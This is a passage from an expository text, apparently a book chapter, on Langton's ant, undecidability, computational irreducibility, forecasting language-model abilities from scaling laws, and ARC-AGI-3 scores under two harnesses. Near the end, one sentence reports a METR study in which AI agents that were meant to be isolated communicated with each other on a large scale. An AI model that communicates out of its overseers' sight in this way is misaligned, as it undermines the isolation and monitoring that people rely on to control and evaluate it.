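| 8 | (0, 1) | White | Right | South |
| 9 | (0, 0) | White | Right | West |
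| 10 | (−1, 0) | Black | Left | South |

At step 5 the ant first reaches a square it has already painted. Its earlier changes to the grid now affect which way it turns, which is feedback through the surroundings, as with the robots and their heaps.

After eight steps there are six black squares around the white starting square, and the pattern looks the same when rotated by half a turn. Gale, Propp and colleagues show in *Further Travels with My Ant* that this symmetry returns after 184, 368 and 472 steps, but they had no satisfying explanation for it. Soon afterwards the symmetry disappears for good, and the ant wanders irregularly over the tangled pattern it has made.

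Then, at about step 10,100 according to *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (Maldonado, Gajardo and colleagues, 2017), the ant begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle leaves it two squares further along a diagonal, facing the same way, with the same pattern of colours around it. Researchers call this the highway. If the grid was blank at the start, the highway must go on for ever, because the squares ahead are all white and so each cycle starts under the same conditions as the last.

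Once the ant starts building its highway, we can predict its position with a single division, as with the glider in the Game of Life. Between step 10,100 and step 1,000,000 the ant completes about 9,518 cycles, which takes it roughly 19,000 columns and 19,000 rows from where the highway began. For the irregular part of the run, nobody has found a method much quicker than following the rules step by step.

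### Other starting patterns

The highway conjecture is that the ant ends up on this same highway from every starting pattern with a finite number of black squares. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. The length of the irregular phase varies widely. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) reports that with a single black square within three squares of the ant, the phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

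They also ran the ant at least a hundred million times from random patterns in an 11-by-11 square, and it reached the highway every time. This isn't conclusive, because a hundred million runs cover only about one in 10²⁸ of the 2¹²¹ possible patterns, and larger patterns may behave differently.

Variants of the ant with more than two colours give a further reason for caution, because some of their long-run behaviours rarely appear in simulations. Each visit changes a square to the next colour in a fixed cycle, and a string of letters gives the turn for each colour, so LLLR means left on the first three colours and right on the fourth. LLLR has at least two long-run behaviours, although *The LLLR generalised Langton's ant* (Lutfalla, 2025) notes a fairly common belief that it has only one. The second, a highway with a cycle of 156 steps, appeared in only 0.12 per cent of the runs in *Ants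 on the highway*. For LLRL, one highway accounted for about two in a billion of the runs that settled down. A hundred million runs of Langton's own ant would probably have missed a behaviour that rare.

Other relatives do not always build a highway. In *Sideways on the highways* (2025), Lutfalla describes one that builds a highway from some finite starting patterns but from another keeps circling a rectangle that keeps growing. The conjecture is therefore false for the family as a whole, although it may still be true for the original ant.

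### Why the ant cannot stay in one place

Whatever the starting pattern, the ant eventually leaves every bounded region. Gale and colleagues credit the first published proof to Bunimovich and Troubetzkoy (1992). To see why, suppose the ant stayed in some bounded region for ever.

1. The ant turns through a right angle at every step, so its moves are alternately horizontal and vertical. Each move also changes the sum of its two coordinates from even to odd or from odd to even. These two alternations stay in step, so the ant always enters a given square horizontally or always enters it vertically. In the table, for example, it returns to (0, 0) at the end of steps 4 and 8, both times vertically.
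2. The region has a limited number of squares and the run never ends, so the ant must visit some squares infinitely often. Call these the permanent squares. It visits every other square only a limited number of times, so after some moment it visits only permanent squares.
3. Find the highest row that contains a permanent square, and take the rightmost permanent square in that row. The squares above it and to its right are not permanent. After the moment in step 2, the ant therefore never comes from either of them and never goes to either of them.
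4. If the ant enters this corner square horizontally, it must come from the left, and a left turn takes it up. If it enters vertically, it must come from below, and a right turn takes it to the right. In each case, one of the two turns leads to a square that it should never visit again.
5. Every visit changes the colour of the corner square, so the ant turns left and right there on alternate visits. Within two visits it makes the forbidden turn. This is a contradiction, so the ant cannot stay in the region.

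The proof shows that the ant will eventually leave any bounded region, but not when or on which side, and it does not rule out the ant's return. It also does not prove the highway conjecture, because an ant that wandered irregularly over an ever larger area would leave every bounded region too.

The guarantee depends on the ant turning at every step. *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018) examines ants that go straight at regular intervals, such as every sixth step. Their horizontal and vertical moves no longer alternate, so the proof fails, and in most cases the ant produces an oscillating pattern.

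*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) proves that the same colouring of a region can never occur twice while the ant is inside, so the ant must leave a region of d squares within 2ᵈ steps. For a 9-by-9 square, this limit is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ steps, and a further argument for square regions reduces it to 3,628,800. Etse found by computer that the true maximum is 679. A square's colour makes no difference until the ant first reaches it, so the program considered both colours only at that point and did not have to try all 2⁸¹ colourings.

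### An ant that computes

The ant can also carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles (2002) proved this in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* by designing patterns that work as logic gates, the elementary parts of a digital circuit.

Their NOT gate, which turns true into false and false into true, has an input square and an output square that starts as false. The ant enters the gate from the left and visits the input. If the input is false, its colour sends the ant along a path through the output, which changes the output to true. If the input is true, the ant takes a path that misses the output, which stays false. Both paths lead to the same exit. With an AND gate and some patterns for crossing and copying signals, any logic circuit can be laid out in rows, which the ant works through one after another.

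A finite pattern is enough for any one circuit, but a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory and running time needs infinitely many gates. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles therefore built theirs from a starting pattern with infinitely many black squares. The pattern is regular enough to have a finite description.

### The machine that does the opposite

What a computer can do limits what anyone can predict about it. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop on a given input or run for ever. No procedure does this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu give the usual argument in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024).

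1. Suppose there is a program called Predictor. It accepts the text of any program together with any input, and always reports correctly whether that program will stop on that input.
2. Use Predictor to build another program, called Contrary. When Contrary receives the text of a program, it asks Predictor whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.
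3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Predictor reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever. If Predictor reports that it will run for ever, it stops.
4. Predictor is wrong in both cases, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on the computer's speed or memory, so a faster computer would not help. Running the program and waiting is not enough either. If it stops, we have our answer, but if it is still running after a year, it may yet stop later.

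People usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which proves that no procedure can always tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem is equivalent to telling whether a machine will stop, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's machines never stop and that the familiar argument about stopping is not in his paper. It appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he supplied almost all the ideas.

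Because the ant can carry out any computation, some questions about it are as hard as the halting problem. One is whether a given block of colours will ever appear on the grid. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed that no single procedure can answer this for all the infinite starting patterns that have a finite description. Maldonado and colleagues later needed only simpler patterns, made of a repeating background with changes to a limited number of squares.

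Neither result covers finite starting patterns, such as a blank grid with a few black squares. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles observed that if the highway conjecture is true, every question of this sort about a finite pattern is decidable. One could run the ant until the highway appeared and calculate everything after that. If the conjecture is false, such questions may be undecidable too, but nobody has shown that they are.

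### Computational irreducibility

The halting problem concerns whether a program will ever stop, however long it runs. A question with a time limit, such as where the ant will be after 5,000 steps, is always decidable because one can run the ant for that long, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) observed that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step. Often there is a quicker way. For example, a formula gives the distance a stone falls in three seconds, without tracking the stone through each hundredth of a second. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that learning its later state takes about as much work as running it. He conjectured that many systems in nature are like this.

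Proving that a system has no shortcut is hard, as Bedau found with the R pentomino, but there is some indirect evidence that the ant has none. Maldonado and colleagues proved that deciding whether the ant visits a given square before a given time is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. If some widely held but unproven assumptions are true, dividing the work among a great many processors would not make it dramatically faster.

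Results of this kind apply to a rule across all its starting patterns. A particular run may still have a shortcut, as the ant's run from a blank grid does from about step 10,100.

### Predicting less in order to predict at all

An irreducible system may still be predictable if we ask for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on 256 simple systems that Wolfram had studied. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

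To describe a row more coarsely, they divided it into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a new rule that worked on the symbols alone. A new rule passed if running the original cells and then summarising them gave the same result as summarising them first and then running the new rule.

In rule 146, a cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as on only if all three of its cells were on. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a block stays on only if both neighbouring blocks are on.

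One can check this on the original cells. Under rule 146, three neighbouring cells can all be on only if those three and the cell on each side of them were all on one step earlier. An unbroken stretch of on cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. A stretch of 101 on cells shrinks to three cells after 49 steps and to one after 50, and it is gone after 51. One can predict this without running a simulation or knowing the rest of the row, but the prediction does not cover the irregular pattern between the stretches.

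Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. The coarse rule may be as complicated as the original, so finding one doesn't necessarily make the original predictable. They don't know whether the other 16 rules have no coarser description or whether their computer search was too limited to find one.

There is less evidence about irreducible systems than the title of their paper suggests. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they considered proven irreducible, since it can act as a universal computer. Their simplest coarse description of it shows that the sequence off, on, off, on, off never appears after the starting row, which reveals very little about what rule 110 does. The prediction for rule 146 is much more informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. They also constructed an irreducible system with an informative coarse description,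 but they did so by running rules 110 and 128 side by side without interaction and leaving rule 110 out of the description. They have shown that a system can be irreducible in detail and still allow coarse predictions, but it is still unclear how often a useful one exists.

### What undecidability does not rule out

No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the same is true of every question about a program's behaviour, except those that have the same answer for all programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever gives a wrong answer. People sometimes conclude from the halting problem that nobody can know what a sufficiently complicated program will do, and Rice's theorem seems to support them.

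But undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. No single procedure can answer them all, though one may still answer many of them. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to predict. A tool called T2 could prove automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Even Contrary is predictable to an outsider who sees what a supposed Predictor reports about it, because Contrary will do the opposite.

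A single program can still be very hard to predict, for reasons specific to it. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program of only a few lines that searches for pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit each time it finds another. Whether it will go on printing for ever is a famous open question, but the halting problem does not imply that the answer is unknowable.

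The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no actual machine has. A deterministic machine with a finite number of states and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. In principle, one can therefore settle any question about its future by running it long enough.

This helps in practice only if the machine is small. A computer can check every combination of the switches on Ashby's homeostat. The walking robot Genghis had about one kilobyte of working memory, or 8,192 bits, which can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, a number with 2,467 digits. Nobody could check them one at a time, and the robot also received input from the ground. For larger machines, the useful proofs cover many states at once, as the argument about the corner square covers every starting pattern of the ant.

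Engineers can design machines to make such proofs much easier. A program is certain to finish if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and the program does not call itself. Programmers of systems that must respond before a deadline often accept restrictions like these. They can also use a checking tool that returns either "proved" or "unknown", and reject every program for which it finds no proof. Undecidability means that a reliable tool of this kind will sometimes fail to prove a good program. The programmer then has to rewrite the program in a form the tool can handle, which takes some effort but does not make the finished product any less certain.

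This option is not available for an existing machine that nobody designed with proof in mind, such as Thompson's circuit. Thompson could not even say which physical effects a proof would have to include. For such a machine, people can look for a proof without knowing whether one exists, or they can run the machine and learn about the cases they try. If the machine is also irreducible, finding out what it will do in an hour's time may take about an hour on equally fast equipment.

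A proof also covers only the question someone thought to ask and the surroundings they included. An engineer could have proved many things about the circuit of Walter's tortoise, such as that a moderate light always turns off the headlamp. But the engineer would not have predicted the tortoise's dance in front of a mirror from those proofs without also thinking of the mirror.

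## Language models and the forecasting of abilities

Nobody designs large language models with proofs in mind either. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A search finds these weights, as with Thompson's circuit, so no engineer chooses them. Training a large model is slow and very expensive, so developers want to know in advance what it will be able to do. They can forecast its average error quite accurately, but predicting whether it will manage a particular task is much harder.

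### Where the feedback lies

Training uses negative feedback, since each error changes the model's weights in a way that makes the same error smaller. Suppose a text begins "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.1. Its loss on that word is 2.30, the negative natural logarithm of 0.1. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the model then gives "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss falls to 1.61.

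Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and its output feeds back through the text. The model produces a token, the software adds it to the text, and the model uses the longer text to produce the next one. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input. If the model writes 17 × 6 = 112 halfway through a calculation, it may base every later line on 112, although it may also correct the mistake. The software often picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

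An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running a program or opening a web page. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its inputs, memory and tools, and carries out the actions it outputs. If an agent edits a program and runs it, the error message it reads next depends on the edit, so feedback runs through the agent's surroundings too. Someone who has only the model's weights therefore has only part of what determines the agent's behaviour, as with the robot that followed a wall.

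### A smooth curve for the average error

Developers do most of the training on ordinary text, a stage called pretraining, and then measure the average loss on text that the model has not seen. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, treat it as well established that this loss falls reliably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. A common formula for the loss L after an amount of computation C is

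L = E + A/C^k

E is the loss that remains however much a model is trained, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Developers estimate E, A and k from small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

Suppose E is 1.7, and three small models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before, have losses of 2.20, 2.10 and 2.02. Subtracting E leaves avoidable losses of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32, which fall by a fifth at each step. A model with a hundred times the computation of the third should have an avoidable loss of 0.32 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20, and a total loss of 1.90.

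According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. But the report includes a counterexample, a task on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 did well.

The loss is predictable partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, just as it is easier to predict what proportion of random fields will produce gliders than whether a particular field will. For the same reason, it reveals little about rare skills. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, which falls almost to zero if it learns to add. This lowers the average loss by only about two millionths,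 too little to notice on the curve.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks on which scores stay flat as models get larger, then rise abruptly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at that size. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have predicted that the larger one could not do arithmetic.

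A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) whether the scoring method had produced many of these jumps. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores no better than one that gets none. When they instead counted how many digits were wrong, the scores improved gradually with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the abilities that appeared abruptly in one large collection of tasks did so under two metrics, both of which give an answer either full credit or none.

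This happens, for example, in tasks with several steps. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, a model has the same probability of success at each, and a single failure spoils the result. The chance of completing the task is then the probability for one step raised to the tenth power. The last column gives the same calculation for a hundred steps.

| Success at each step | Success at all 10 steps | Success at all 100 steps |
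|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 11% | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A moderate improvement in the model's success rate per step, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises its success on the ten-step task from 11 to 60 per cent. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 makes little difference over ten steps, but it takes the model from failing most hundred-step tasks to completing most of them. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with a success rate of 0.6 per cent will score zero on about three out of four fifty-question tests.

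Someone who had measured the individual steps could have forecast this rise. If three successive models succeed at each step with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each completes fewer than 3 per cent of the ten-step tasks, but a forecaster who expects the next model to reach 0.8 will expect it to complete 11 per cent. This only works if the forecaster knows what the steps are, which is obvious for long addition but not for finding a mathematical proof. The assumption of independence may also fail, because a model that makes one mistake may build on it, as in the calculation with 112. A model may also check its work. If it repairs half its mistakes, a success rate of 0.9 per step becomes 0.95, and it completes 60 per cent of the tasks instead of 35.

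The abrupt rise still matters under Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. People who use a model to write a program want the whole program to run, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for them. Their argument shows that a model's usefulness can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the model.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggest another source of jumps in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting weights. On some tasks, each run either learned the skill or did not, and the proportion that learned it changed gradually with model size. A developer who trains only one model of each size will therefore see a jump, at a size that depends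 partly on luck. For such a skill, the proportion of runs that will learn it may be the most that anyone can forecast.

Researchers also disagree about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the meaning from complexity science, in which a system of many parts has new higher-level properties that can be described with far fewer variables than the parts require. A jump in a test score is not by itself evidence of such properties. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules for rows of cells would be closer to this meaning. Wei and colleagues' definition also differs from Bedau's, because it depends on comparing models of different sizes, not on whether anyone could derive an ability without running the model.

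### Forecasting particular tasks

Developers still want to know how a model will do on particular tasks, so researchers have tried to get from the loss to the task scores. The simplest hope is that a task score y depends on the loss x through a formula such as

y = a × e^(cx) + b

One can then fit a, b and c to small models, predict the large model's loss and calculate its score from that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho tested how often this would work. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study, in which Gadre and colleagues had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. They then sorted the tasks by the shape of the relationship between loss and score.

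Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, followed the formula closely. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, and some reversed direction. Others were too noisy to show a clear curve or had no trend. Some tasks showed a breakthrough, where the score stayed flat before rising steeply. The 28 included well-known tests of reading and common sense. Separating a noisy curve from a good fit is partly a matter of judgement, so other researchers might classify a few tasks differently, but that would hardly turn 39 per cent into a large majority.

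The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and other material, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. They kept the models and test scores the same and changed only the text used to measure the loss. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to reach them sooner when it was measured on computer code in a hundred programming languages.

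They then compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. The trends clearly differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores reversed direction as the loss fell, while the other group's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

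All these models were small by the standards of 2026; the second group's had between 20 million and a billion weights. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that the two studies might share unknown biases and that better methods might make task scores easier to forecast. Their results therefore do not show that 61 per cent of tasks are unpredictable in principle, but a developer who assumes without checking that a new task will follow the formula will often be wrong.

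Average scores over several tasks are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different methods for making the most of a limited supply of text. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tasks against the loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on individual tasks vary considerably during training, especially for small models, and cites several studies in which averages over tasks were more predictable.

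This is to be expected if much of the irregularity is noise. If the scores on eight tasks each vary by about 4 percentage points for independent reasons, their average varies by only 4/√8, or 1.4 points. But averaging can also hide real changes. If a model gains 3 points on seven tasks and loses 13 on the eighth, its average rises by 1 point, even though it has become less useful to someone who needs it for the eighth task.

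Researchers can also forecast a measure that changes more smoothly than accuracy. On three harder tests, the models in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* were hardly better than chance, so the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. They used bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode the answer divided by its length in bytes. For example, if a model gives a four-byte correct answer a probability of 1/16, encoding it takes 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the figure falls to 0.5 bits per byte, although the model may still prefer a wrong answer. The measure can therefore show progress before accuracy improves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that it requires a fixed set of answers and may not track the performance people care about.

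### What the loss leaves out

The same paper cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do. One possible reason is that they learned from different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size or design. This helps a developer plan a larger model on familiar data, but it is less useful for comparing the models of rival companies, which train on different text.

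After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change task scores a great deal, even when the computation spent on pretraining stays the same. The paper therefore forecasts a limit instead of a single score, using results from many models to estimate the level that only the best reach with a given amount of pretraining. A developer could use such a limit to judge what is attainable, but not whether the next model will attain it.

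In chemistry, where models learn from written descriptions of molecules instead of ordinary text, a falling loss can be even less informative. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss fell consistently as model size, data or computation increased, but predictions of molecular properties did not improve as consistently. Increasing the training data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped, but a further increase to 5.3 billion brought smaller gains and in some cases made the predictions worse.

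*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes training a separate neural network to forecast task scores. This network receives the loss on each individual token, along with the model's earlier task scores, and produces a range of likely future scores. The usual forecasts assume that the average loss is enough to predict every task score, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve, starting at chance, rising and then levelling off. Using the individual losses could help with the problem of the sums, because an improvement on one token in a million disappears in the average but not in the full list. However, the forecasting network's own reliability has to be tested on new models.

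### An index and a single benchmark in 2026

The strongest commercial models show a similar contrast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, into one index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and a later analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. Forecasters have done worse with single benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

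Epoch's trend is not guaranteed to continue either. Epoch estimates that the index rose only about half as fast before April 2024 as it has since, so a forecast made in 2023 from the earlier trend would have been much too low.

Part of the contrast arises because an index can keep rising, whereas a benchmark score has to stay between 0 and 100 per cent. If all the problems on a benchmark are about equally hard, a steady improvement in ability will raise the score from near 0 to near 100 per cent in a short time. A forecaster who slightly misjudges how hard the problems are will then be wrong about the date by a few months, but may be wrong about the score on a given day by 50 points.

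Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose steeply between May and September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions.

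Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, would not have helped much in predicting scores on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, where a model works out a visual rule from a few examples, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6.

The benchmark's designers also made a prediction that failed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they had expected before the launch that even an AI that could solve the games might need many more actions than a person. Under the more favourable of two test conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels, and on average about half as many per level. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. If so,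 the main obstacle is discovering the rules, and a model that narrowly fails to do this may seem much further from success than it is.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and published the results together. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that the model's developer designed. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens the record of the game when it gets too long.

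ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model could do before each action.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. It made a large difference with the Standard harness, but more reasoning did not always help, and Astra did twice as well with none as with a little. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

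OpenAI had already investigated this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. The researchers examined its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

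OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible and ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it. The official harness had cut one of the model's feedback loops, so the model could no longer use its conclusions about a game in its next decision unless they also appeared in the notes. The Didabots are a close parallel, since they built no heaps when their sensors were at the front, even though their program was the same.

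There is still a good reason to use a standard harness. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports ARC Prize's reply that a common set-up without special settings keeps the comparison between companies fair. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW describes how the claim spread that Astra had scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, and admits having repeated it. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, an eightfold increase rather than a thirteenfold one.

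The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter score better indicates what Astra can do in products with the same memory features, so neither is its one true score. A low score under one harness may only mean that nobody has yet found the conditions under which the model performs best. The comparison under the Standard harness is also not perfectly fair, because models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning lose more when a harness discards it.

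By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. ARC Prize's table does not give the harness for each score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches the Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78, which comes from the Standard harness, so the column mixes results from both harnesses. The rise from July to November therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

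ARC Prize acknowledges that its games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, are much simpler than the real world, where an agent's surroundings may include other agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a large scale. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this, even with a harness well suited to that agent.

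## Judging what a system can do from its construction or its behaviour

People often judge a machine without testing it, or after watching it only briefly. Some conclude from its construction that it cannot do something. Others conclude from its behaviour that something equally rich must be going on inside. Each argument depends on a premise that people rarely state.

### From construction to inability

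One version of the argument from construction is about parts:

1. Each part of the machine can do only something very simple.
2. A whole cannot do what none of its parts can do.
3. Therefore the machine cannot do X.

The second premise is false. No single logic gate can add two long numbers, but enough gates connected together can.

Another version is about instructions:

1. The machine does only what people have told it to do.
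2. Nobody has told it how to do X.
3. Therefore the machine cannot do X.

The first premise can mean two things. If it means that every step follows the program, it is true of a working computer. But the conclusion follows only if people also foresee everything those steps will lead to, and they often do not.

The best-known statement of this version is Ada Lovelace's remark in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and had no pretensions to originate anything. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about it, but she also warned that people who have overrated an invention tend to undervalue it afterwards. She thought the design alone would not convince everybody that the engine could, or could not, follow the whole of mathematical analysis,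 and that only building and using it would.

The same notes contain an example of the two meanings. Lovelace worked out how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a series of fractions that appears in many formulas. Twenty-five operation cards were enough to calculate any number of terms. Someone who prepared those cards would know how to order the engine to calculate the hundredth number without knowing what it was.

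### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated hastily. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

Turing thought the objection that machines can never surprise us came from a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were so, anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can always win.

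Turing's reply refutes the claim about surprise but does little to show what machines can do, because a machine with a loose wire can also be surprising. Like Walter's remark about the mirror dance, Turing's examples also concern things that could have been foreseen with more care.

Turing also argued that people have seen thousands of machines, each made for one narrow purpose and with little variety in its behaviour, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English. He thought that many of the supposed limits came from the very small storage of the machines people had seen.

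### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel had written a program that, after eight or ten hours of play, was better at checkers (draughts) than he was. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes what he gave it: the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of quantities that might matter in a position. He did not know how much weight each quantity deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a move.

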